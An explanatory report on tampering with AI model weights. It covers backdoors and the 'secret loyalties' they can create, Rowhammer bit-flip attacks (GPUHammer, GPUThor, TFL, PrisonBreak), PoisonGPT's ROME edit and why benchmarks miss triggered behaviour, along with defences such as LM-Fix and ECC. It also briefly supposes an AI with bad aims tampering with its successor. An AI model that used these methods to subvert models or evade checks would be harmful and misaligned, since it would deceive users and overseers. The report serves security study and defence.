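# Tampering with the weights of AI models: how it is done, who could do it and how it is found

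## What model weights are and who can change them

Weight tampering means changing, without authorisation, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model turns inputs into outputs. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on a very large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but someone who can overwrite them can change what the model does without altering its training data or the software around it.

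### Neurons, layers and checkpoints

A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the output of the layer below as its input. The layers contain small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. Training sets both the weights and the biases. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts the biases among the weights.

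Suppose a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of zero receives the inputs 2 and 3. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. A common function turns every negative sum into zero, so the neuron outputs zero. If someone changes the second weight from −1 to 1, the sum becomes 4 and the neuron outputs 4. Nothing in the file marks the change, because the new value is one number among billions and no name or comment explains what the old one was for.

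Models vary widely in size. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main service for sharing models. The models people downloaded in 2025 had a mean of 20.8 billion weights but a median of 406 million, because a few very large models, such as Kimi K2 with a trillion weights, raise the mean.

While a model trains, its weights are in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. That memory loses its contents in a crash, so the training software regularly saves the weights to disk in a file or set of files called a checkpoint. A training checkpoint is larger than the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the checkpoint for a model of 70 billion weights at about 840 gigabytes, because the software stores three four-byte numbers for each weight: the weight and two running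 averages that guide further training. The copy that people run leaves out the averages and usually stores each weight in two bytes or fewer, so the same model takes up 140 gigabytes or less.

### How tampering differs from poisoning and theft

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the weights indirectly, by planting examples in the data that the developer uses to train the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the attacker needs no inside access, because anyone can put text on public web pages that a developer may later collect. But they add that the attacker can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters, or whether it has the intended effect if it does.

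Unlike data poisoning, direct tampering requires write access, meaning the ability to change a checkpoint or the copy of it in a machine's memory. The attacker picks the new values and doesn't have to get anything past data filters. The training data also stay clean, so an auditor who searches them for planted text will find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless rank poisoning as the greater danger. The direct attack that worries them is the model swap, in which someone replaces the legitimate model with an altered one prepared elsewhere. A swap can combine both methods, since the attacker may create the altered model by poisoning its training and then use write access to install it.

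Stealing weights is a different offence from tampering with them. Information security conventionally has three aims: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody has altered the data without permission) and availability (the system runs when people need it). Theft breaches confidentiality, while tampering breaches integrity. Most published work concerns confidentiality. RAND limited its 2024 study to theft, copying and mimicry, though it acknowledged that integrity is important. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), also concerns disclosure, in this case of research know-how. Banerjee and Aarne complain that nobody has written an equivalent framework for integrity.

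Defences against theft only partly protect against tampering. A thief needs read access and has to move a very large file out of the developer's systems, so RAND suggests, among other measures, capping outgoing data, for instance at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. This cap doesn't stop a tamperer, who doesn't have to take anything out. Even after a developer has published a model, its users still depend on getting the weights that the developer released. RAND's claim that securing specific copies of a published model no longer has any value is therefore right about secrecy but wrong about integrity.

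California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The duty therefore does not cover public copies. The law also counts unauthorised modification of weights as a critical safety incident, but only if it results in death or bodily injury (text at ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

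### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or slower and more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker while it otherwise works normally. An attacker can do either with the same write access.

The crudest form of subversion is a constant slant, such as sympathy for one government's positions, which evaluators can expose by asking about sensitive subjects often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of a coding model that writes vulnerable software when the context suggests a US government project, and a military drone that fails to engage targets bearing a certain mark. The most advanced form they describe is a "secret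 loyalty", where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf in any situation, without a trigger. In 2026 they judged that models were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

Sabotage is easier to notice, in their view, because a damaged model does worse on tests. They add that direct changes to weights leave clear traces. If someone sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file. If someone adds random noise, the model's error jumps, and developers routinely record that error at each checkpoint. But both examples are blunt sabotage, so they are little evidence of how easily developers would notice a small edit aimed at a single behaviour.

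Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely to tamper with model weights. They call insiders moderately likely, including junior engineers with hands-on access and executives who can override security controls. Terrorist groups come next, with less chance of success. Ordinary criminals have little to gain, since ransomware pays better. The list also includes AI systems, because companies increasingly use models to help build other models, and a model with bad aims could tamper with its successor if nothing prevented it.

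### From the training cluster to the server

Several groups handle a checkpoint before anyone uses the model. In the training cluster, the training program must be able to write to the weights, and the engineers who run it and the administrators of the machines can normally do so too. Training systems save checkpoints often, typically every five minutes in the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). Checking for tampering is hardest at this stage because the weights are supposed to change at every step, so there is no fixed reference copy to compare them with.

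The cluster saves checkpoints to storage, usually a file system spread over many machines, where developers keep several from different points in the run. Other jobs then fetch them. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this happened at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, when a checkpoint had to be rearranged for a different set of machines. Over six months, 1,870 of these fetches were to resume a training run, 13,080 were to move a checkpoint to another stage of training, and 19,844 were to test one. About 95% were therefore for something other than resuming the original run. Many of these uses require only read access, but under ByteDance's earlier practice, separate jobs downloaded each checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new version, so they also needed write access.

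Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that training a large model takes many teams, "which results in many people with access to the model weights". It recommends least privilege, which means giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the whole of the relevant development team may have access, and researchers may make copies that nobody tracks centrally. The third level, which RAND designed to stop insiders and criminal gangs, allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some wanted a total in the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.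 All of these limits target copying, which is a separate matter from how many people may *alter* a checkpoint.

Hugging Face's ordinary model repositories track the history of every file. The company also offers "buckets" for training checkpoints and similar files. Files in a bucket can be overwritten and have no version control, so after an overwrite the service has no earlier version to compare with the new one.

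Many models never leave the developer's own systems. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose checkpoint anyone can download, the checkpoint goes into a public repository, where account settings determine who can change it. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles. Members with the read role can only view and download models. Contributors can also change the repositories they created. Members with the write or admin role can change, rename or delete any of the organisation's models. Programs log in with access tokens, strings of characters used in place of a password. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a write token works on every repository its owner can write to, whereas a "fine-grained" token can be limited to a single model. Anyone who finds a leaked write token can change the same repositories as its owner until somebody revokes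 it. For automated release systems, Hugging Face offers short-lived tokens that the system requests for each run, so there is no permanent token to leak.

The account that publishes the file is often not the developer's. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who convert models into formats that need fewer computing resources, often by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most popular of the original developers. Even when done honestly, quantization changes nearly every weight, so the result can't match the developer's file byte for byte, and a signature on the original doesn't cover it.

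*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) names three ways an attacker might have write access to a model's weights before they reach the user: as a malicious maintainer, through a hijacked publishing account, or by intercepting the file between a mirror site and the user. One tampered download can affect a large deployment. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that such a deployment may count as a single download, because a company fetches the model once and then runs its own copy, and cloud services may do the same. From then on, the people who can change that copy are the company's or cloud provider's administrators, and a correction at the repository doesn't reach it unless they download the model again.

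To answer users, a server copies the checkpoint from disk into GPU memory. The serving program and whoever administers the machine can write to that memory. Cloud providers commonly run several customers' work on one machine. One customer's program normally cannot write to another's memory, but at its third level RAND still recommends machines that no other organisation uses. Checking the stored file does not detect changes to the copy in memory. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want operators to compare the running model, at intervals, with a reference hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved weights.

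An attacker can also tamper with the files distributed alongside a model's weights. A model usually comes with a chat template, a small file that formats a conversation as input for the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in this file without changing any weights.

### Why benchmark scores miss it

Researchers describe a backdoor with two figures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If it appears on 992 of 1,000 inputs that contain the trigger, the rate is 99.2%. Clean performance is the tampered model's score on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Both figures matter because, even if the success rate were high, people would notice a model that had visibly broken down. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a study of three small language models, reports a success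 rate of 99.2% on the kind of text its backdoors targeted, while the models' ordinary abilities stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original level.

How much would a buyer notice? Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the original model gets 80% right. If tampering turns one right answer into a wrong one, the score falls by 1/10,000, or 0.01 points. The score is uncertain by far more than that, because the questions are only a sample of those the tester might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent right-or-wrong questions:

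√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.004

The standard error is 0.4 points, forty times the effect of the altered answer, and the 95% interval runs from about 79.2% to 80.8%. If one tester scores the original and another scores the suspect copy on a fresh set of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57 points. The copy would then have to get about 110 fewer answers right before the gap passed the conventional threshold for significance. Small benchmarks have much larger standard errors. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the standard error is 3.1 points for a model that scores 80%.

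A tester can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one, which Miller recommends for any comparison of two models. Chance differences in which questions were drawn then largely cancel out. This helps even more with tampering, because the tester only needs to know whether two files behave identically, not how well they would do on unseen questions. One changed answer shows that they don't, provided the software introduces no randomness. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same weights can give different answers on two runs. The method also needs a trusted copy of the original, which someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger may not have.

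Comparing the answers one by one also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. If an edit turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the score stays the same although 200 answers have changed. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* found opposite changes cancelling out in its models' net accuracy, and recommends reporting errors separately for each class of answer.

None of this helps against a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test. If the edit affects only triggered inputs, the tampered model gives the same answers as the original on all 10,000 questions and gets the same score, whether the attack success rate is 10% or 100%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that act as agents, operating software on a user's behalf. Neither benchmarks nor an informal look at the weights will readily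 find a planted behaviour in such a model. Once the agent acts on it, the behaviour may show up as odd file changes or network traffic, if someone keeps and reads logs that the agent can't control.

Lengthening a test only very slowly raises the chance that it includes the trigger. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. On a test of that length, a single altered answer would lower the score by 0.00003 percentage points.

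## GPUHammer, 2025: memory faults that wreck a model

A program that shares a GPU with someone else's model normally can't write to that model's memory. Rowhammer gets around this by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips. A program that reads some memory cells often enough can flip bits in neighboring cells that it has no permission to change. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer to wreck five image classifiers running on an NVIDIA GPU, each with a single flipped bit. This was the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU with its own memory.

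### How reading memory can change it

Computers and GPUs keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read one cell. Charge slowly leaks away, so the hardware restores, or refreshes, every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Activating a row also makes its neighbours leak a little faster. If a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

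Researchers first described the effect systematically in 2014, and later memory was easier to disturb. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which it took 139,000 activations to flip a bit in DDR3, an older kind of main memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers have repeatedly defeated it.

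GPUs were a harder target. Their memory takes about four times as long to respond, the hardware refreshes it more often, and NVIDIA doesn't publish its layout. Lin and colleagues made up for the slow responses by running many operations in parallel on the GPU. On the card they attacked, flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row between refreshes.

### The attack on five image classifiers

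Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, memory made for graphics cards. They targeted four of its memory banks, which are independent sections of a chip, and found eight bits they could flip. The same method produced no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080.

They then ran five well-known classifiers with 16-bit weights on ImageNet, which tests how well a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of four flippable bits, they tried flipping the bit in 50 different weights per model and reported the worst result. Two of the bits fell on the top bit of a weight's exponent, the most significant part of the weight. The other two fell in the fraction, where flips made little difference.

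| Model | Accuracy before | Worst result, exponent bit | Worst result, fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, is in percentage points. Relative to its original accuracy, ResNet50 lost more than 99%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, so the damaged models did no better than chance. The table shows the worst of 50 attempts, but the attack didn't depend on a rare hit. For one of the two exponent bits, the models had lost, on average, more than 99% of their accuracy within eight attempts. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

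The attacker needed only an ordinary user's right to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with no access to the checkpoint, the training data or the victim's account. Some cloud services allow this by letting several customers take turns on one card, each for a fraction of a second, while everyone's data stay in memory. The attack also required that the victim's weights be close to memory the attacker could read, and that the card's error correction be off. NVIDIA sells two features that stop this version of the attack by keeping customers' data in separate parts of memory or by giving one customer the whole GPU.

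This was sabotage, in the terms introduced earlier. The attacker had crude write access, limited to a few bits that the chip's flaws exposed. The damage would be obvious to anyone who tested the running model, but developers usually run their benchmarks before deployment. The checkpoint on disk also stays intact, so any signature on it remains valid, and reloading the model removes the fault.

### Why one bit is enough

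A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. Except for special cases at the ends of the range, its size is

(1 + *f*/1,024) × 2^(*e* − 15)

For the weight 0.5, *f* is 0 and *e* is 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768, which is 65,536 times its original value. Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2. All such numbers have a top exponent bit of 0, so flipping it makes them larger. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and a weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid value. By contrast, the two fraction bits that Lin and colleagues flipped can change a weight by at most about 6%.

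The error then spreads through the network. The neuron from the previous section had weights 0.5 and −1 and inputs 2 and 3, so its sum was −2 and it output zero. The flip changes the 0.5 to 32,768, and the sum becomes 32,768 × 2 − 3 = 65,533. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format is 65,504, so if the software stores the result in that format, it becomes infinity. Each neuron in the next layer that receives this output multiplies it by a weight and adds it to other inputs that may be only a few units in size. The faulty value dominates the sum, and the neuron passes the error on to the following layer.

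The damage a flip can do depends on the number format. In the 32-bit format, the same flip would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, but none of the bits Lin and colleagues could flip fell in that position, so their flips did little damage to 32-bit models. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has the same exponent range as the 32-bit format and is just as vulnerable to this flip. In models stored as 8-bit integers, every value stays between −128 and 127 whichever bit flips. Flipping the top bit of a 5 gives −123, which is a large error for one weight but far smaller than a factor of 65,536.

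### From classifiers to language models

Two studies from 2019 had already reported that bit flips could ruin a model's accuracy. *Terminal Brain Damage* simulated flips in image classifiers. Lin and colleagues report that it found one flip in the top exponent bit could cut accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of a model's weights were vulnerable. The other study introduced the Bit-Flip Attack, which searches a model for the bits that do the most damage when flipped. The attack reduced a ResNet classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, according to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In 2020 *DeepHammer* used Rowhammer to make such flips in a computer's main memory, and GPUHammer later did the same on GPUs, where most models now run.

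Some researchers expected language models to be sturdier because they have far more weights and much redundancy. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, compare several attacks that contradict this. In their table, one flip by their earlier method, SBFA, cuts the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, to 0% on tests of reading comprehension, arithmetic and trivia. The same happens with the 8-bit version, which Guo and colleagues say should be more robust. A model in this state usually produces nonsense, which users notice at once. Another method, SilentStriker, leaves the model writing fluent sentences that are mostly wrong. With 50 flips, no model in the comparison scored above 13% on any of the three tests.

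*TFL* describes an attack that changes a model's answers to chosen questions. Guo and colleagues picked two questions, who was the first president of the United States and which mountain is the highest, and chose a false answer to each. In the BF16 versions of the models, the attack took three bit flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen then named William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, but still scored 85% on the arithmetic test, 71% on reading and 52% on trivia. The table has no scores for the untouched models, so we can't tell how much ability they lost.

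The number of flips needed and the damage to the model depended heavily on the answers the attackers chose. Making Qwen output "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", which it would never have produced otherwise, took 32 flips and lowered its arithmetic score to 60%. In the same comparison, two plausible falsehoods took four flips and left the score at 81%. This is small-scale subversion, and it requires more than GPUHammer did because the attacker must have a complete copy of the model and be able to flip particular bits.

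GPUHammer measured accuracy on models whose weights Rowhammer had corrupted in GPU memory. Guo and colleagues used software on a server to find which bits to flip, then used Rowhammer on an old desktop computer. Its two DDR3 modules had about 5.5 million bits that they could flip. They also tested a DDR4 module. They don't report separate scores for models altered by Rowhammer. A model of 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, and both set-ups had 8, so neither could have held the whole model at once. The scores are therefore best read as results of simulation. The hardware work is evidence that an attacker can place chosen flips in older main memory, but it didn't involve GPU memory.

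Yan and colleagues make the bolder claim that changing a single bit can turn an AI malicious. They changed one bit at a time in the files of Qwen and DeepSeek models and compared 15 bits they had selected as dangerous with 15 chosen at random. Average accuracy was 57.3% after the random flips and 5.2% after flips in the most harmful group. Most bits in a model therefore seem to matter little, but changing one of a few critical bits can ruin it. As an example of a malicious AI, they cite an altered model that output "humans should be exterminated" in reply to a user. Its accuracy was near 5%, however, so it was closer to a broken model than to one that does what an attacker wants.

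They also report an attack on a running machine that flipped a chosen bit in 31.7 seconds and cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The stated rate of 464.3 attacks per second is puzzling. If each attack were a single memory access, there would be about 30 in a 64-millisecond refresh period, but flipping a bit in DDR4 takes thousands. The claim is plausible only if each attack is something larger, such as a burst of accesses.

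### Error correction and how GPUThor broke it

The standard protection against memory faults is an error-correcting code, or ECC. For every 16 bytes of data, the hardware on NVIDIA's workstation cards stores one extra byte computed from them. With this byte, the hardware can correct one flipped bit in the group, or detect two flipped bits without being able to repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, and the hardware then changes the wrong bit.

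GPUHammer's eight flips were all in different rows, so ECC would have repaired every one. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn ECC on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell. Many systems run with ECC off because it reduces performance and usable memory. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

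In the spring of 2026 researchers turned from attacking weights directly to attacking page tables, the GPU's record of which program may use which part of memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how bit flips in these tables let an ordinary program read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory, including the weights of any model on the card. The program could then take over the host computer, even when the host used an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of its memory a device can reach. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reports two similar attacks by other teams, which worked only with the IOMMU off. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped all three attacks.

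The Toronto laboratory behind GPUHammer later found a far more intense way to disturb the memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, where GPUHammer had produced 16, and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. Across four banks on each of four cards, with ECC off, they counted 387 double flips and two triple flips that ECC could not have corrected.

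The A6000 was the only card the researchers could test with ECC on. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that had disabled ECC and gave customers no way to enable it. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, roughly one for every hour of the attack. Each stopped all programs on the GPU until someone reset it. One further error was silent. The hardware counted it as corrected but left wrong data in memory. After about four days of preparation, the researchers used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer while ECC was on.

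Silent errors are the worrying kind for a model's owner, because a weight may be wrong without anything crashing. They were also rare, with one for every 94 errors that shut down the card. Administrators would probably notice an attack on this scale from repeated resets or from a jump in corrected errors, which they can monitor.

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary for members by OSG (2026), the security team of an American research-computing network, operators should combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares a GPU with whom, and prefer data-centre products where security matters most. ECC alone is no longer a complete defence. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem either, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers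 see no complete fix without new hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes exist, as do memory designs that count how often each row is activated, but nobody has yet measured the overhead the counting designs would add on GPUs.

### Which memory is affected

On GPUs, the two Toronto studies found flips only in GDDR6, and only on some cards that use it.

| Memory | GPUs tested | Flips |
|---|---|---|
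| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 | A30 | No |
| HBM2e | A100 (GPUHammer's method only) | No |

The affected cards are common in workstations and available from cloud providers. The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, memory that stacks chips on top of one another. No test in the table flipped a bit on these GPUs, but better attacks might. Improvements to the attack increased the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in a year. Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that laboratory equipment had already flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU, after around 20,000 activations.

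The table includes no card with GDDR7 or HBM3, the memory in newer GPUs such as the RTX 5090 and the H100. Both types have error correction built into the memory chips, which hides single flips and makes an attack harder, but several flips close together could still get past it. Bit flips have a longer history in ordinary main memory. Researchers have caused them in DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5, and Guo and colleagues cite recent work that did so reliably on DDR5. A model that runs on a computer's processor uses this memory, so it is exposed too.

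### Checking the model while it runs

Operators can also check the model itself, whatever type of memory holds it. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the running model a fixed test text and compares the raw numbers from its last layer with those recorded when the model was known to be clean. Any difference means something has changed. This check is much more sensitive than a benchmark, because a flip that leaves every answer the same may still alter these numbers.

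The researchers tested *LM-Fix* by flipping random bits in software, one at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models with between 1 and 30 billion weights. With a test text of 200 tokens, or word fragments, it detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, with an average of 94.7%. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. When several bits flipped at once, detection came close to 100%. *LM-Fix* also detected every attempt with the flips from PrisonBreak, an attack that uses up to 25 of them to remove a language model's safety training, but the researchers tested this on only one model and again flipped the bits in software.

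Running the check after every response slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%. A test text of 1,000 tokens raised the lowest detection rate to 96.8%, but the slowdown then reached 28.9% for the smallest model. Operators could instead check every few minutes, which Tahmasivand and colleagues argue would still be useful because Rowhammer is slow. They cite about 30 hours per memory bank for GPUHammer. GPUThor has since made bit flips far more frequent, which weakens that argument.

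*LM-Fix* can also repair the damage. It stores extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and uses it to find the changed weights and recompute their exact original values, up to 50 in each layer. This was more than a hundred times faster than reloading the whole model. If faults keep returning, it alerts an administrator. It isn't designed to distinguish attacks from accidental bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays or failing chips.

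If someone altered the checkpoint before the server loaded it, *LM-Fix* would not detect the change, because it would record the altered model's output as its reference.

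## PoisonGPT, 2023: one false fact in a public model

In July 2023 the security company Mithril Security put a language model on Hugging Face that named Yuri Gagarin, rather than Neil Armstrong, as the first person on the moon. As Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT*, the company took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI with 6 billion weights, and changed one fact in it after training. The company then published the result under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

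### The borrowed name

The account was called "EleuterAI", without the "h". Mithril needed only this new account and a copy of a public file that it could edit. It did not have to break into EleutherAI's repository, where only the group's administrators can upload models. The attack therefore depended on users failing to notice the missing letter.

Huynh and Hardouin call the impersonation optional. An attacker can instead publish an edited model openly, as an improvement on the original. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a model that summarises news better, as its publisher advertises, but that the publisher has also secretly edited to favour one political view. Hugging Face doesn't verify that a model results from the training its publisher describes, so the edits would go unnoticed.

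According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the fake page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but the warning did not mention that the model gave a false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Mithril had publicly announced what it had done; no scanner or suspicious user had exposed it.

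### A layer treated as a memory

Mithril used a published method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study how language models store facts. They gave a model the start of a sentence, for example about the location of the Space Needle, and scrambled the numbers that represented the subject. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. A single state could recover 8.7 points. The results pointed to layers that retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

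ROME was a way to test this idea. It treats part of a layer as a memory that links subjects to their attributes. That part receives a list of numbers, called the key, that identifies the subject, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*. The result, called the value, represents the attributes the model associates with that subject. If the table stores the facts, changing it should change the model's output about the subject.

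A toy memory with two-number keys shows how one link can change while another stays the same. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1), and the table has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 5). Multiplying the table by each key gives (3, 1) for the Space Needle and (2, 5) for the Eiffel Tower. Suppose later layers turn (2, 5) into "Paris" and (4, 1) into "Rome". Adding a second table with the rows (0, 2) and (0, −4) changes the Eiffel Tower's value to (4, 1) and leaves the Space Needle's at (3, 1). The added table is called rank-one because it is the product of one column, (2, −4), and one row, (0, 1).

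Real keys have thousands of numbers and overlap. If the Louvre had the key (0.6, 0.8), the same edit would shift its value by four fifths as much as the Eiffel Tower's, and the model might start placing the Louvre in Rome too. ROME limits this damage. Among all tables that give the chosen key *k*\* its new value *v*\*, it picks the one that changes the other links least:

minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ subject to *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*

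Here *Ŵ* is the edited table, and *K* and *V* hold the existing keys and values, which the method estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The change has a small effect but can involve many weights. Youssef and colleagues say such an edit can change up to 1% of a model's weights, which for GPT-J would be as many as 60 million, whereas GPUHammer flipped a single bit. Anyone who compared the file with EleutherAI's original would have seen the difference immediately.

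A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a different kind of language model, cites earlier evidence that editing doesn't always work best in the places this sort of tracing identifies. This matters for research on how models store facts, but not to an attacker who only needs the model's answer to change.

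### What the benchmark could show

Huynh and Hardouin found that the edited model's accuracy differed by 0.1% from the original's on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. They concluded that a platform using such a test to screen models would have accepted both.

That conclusion holds, and the result also shows that the edit hadn't wrecked the model. But ToxiGen has no questions about who landed on the moon, so it could not have detected the false fact. The result also doesn't support the further claim that the model "operates accurately" on every other prompt, and if anything it counts slightly against it. Provided both models judged the same statements and the scoring involved no randomness, a gap of 0.1 points means that at least one answer in a thousand changed, on a subject unrelated to space travel. Mithril published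 no scores on a test of factual knowledge.

Meng and colleagues had tested ROME more thoroughly. They compiled a set of 21,919 false statements, called CounterFact, and tried 2,000 of them on GPT-J, one at a time. After the edit, the model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. They also asked about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer was still right, such as other places in Seattle if an edit moved the Space Needle out of the city. The original model preferred the right answer for 83.0% of these questions, and the edited models for 78.9%. After ordinary retraining on the same false statements, the figure was 10.3%.

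A broad test of knowledge would probably have missed even this. On GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, accuracy on unrelated facts drawn from a large pool was 24.2% both before and after editing with ROME, while accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. Meng and colleagues explain that the damage is most likely close to the edited fact, which random questions rarely test. A tester would need to know which fact had changed to choose questions close to it.

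### How far one edit spreads

*But is it really in Rome?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that Mithril changed one fact and nothing else. It reports informal experiments with ROME, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower there whenever the prompt named it. But when the prompt asked about Rome without naming the tower, the model described the Colosseum, and when the prompt asked about Paris, the model still placed the tower in Paris. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model still answered French when the prompt described her by one of her films instead of naming her.

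Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction, so changing the reverse statement takes a second edit. PoisonGPT probably had the same weakness. It named Gagarin when asked about the first person on the moon, but may well have given the usual answer when asked what Neil Armstrong was famous for. A teacher who asked both questions would have noticed the contradiction, though models of that generation often contradicted themselves even when nobody had tampered with them.

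Edits also change outputs they were not meant to change. In the essay, changing what cheese is made from sometimes changed the answers for cheddar, feta or gouda as well, but did not affect the French word "fromage". The essay also cites a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Given a remark about the Louvre followed by "Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome".

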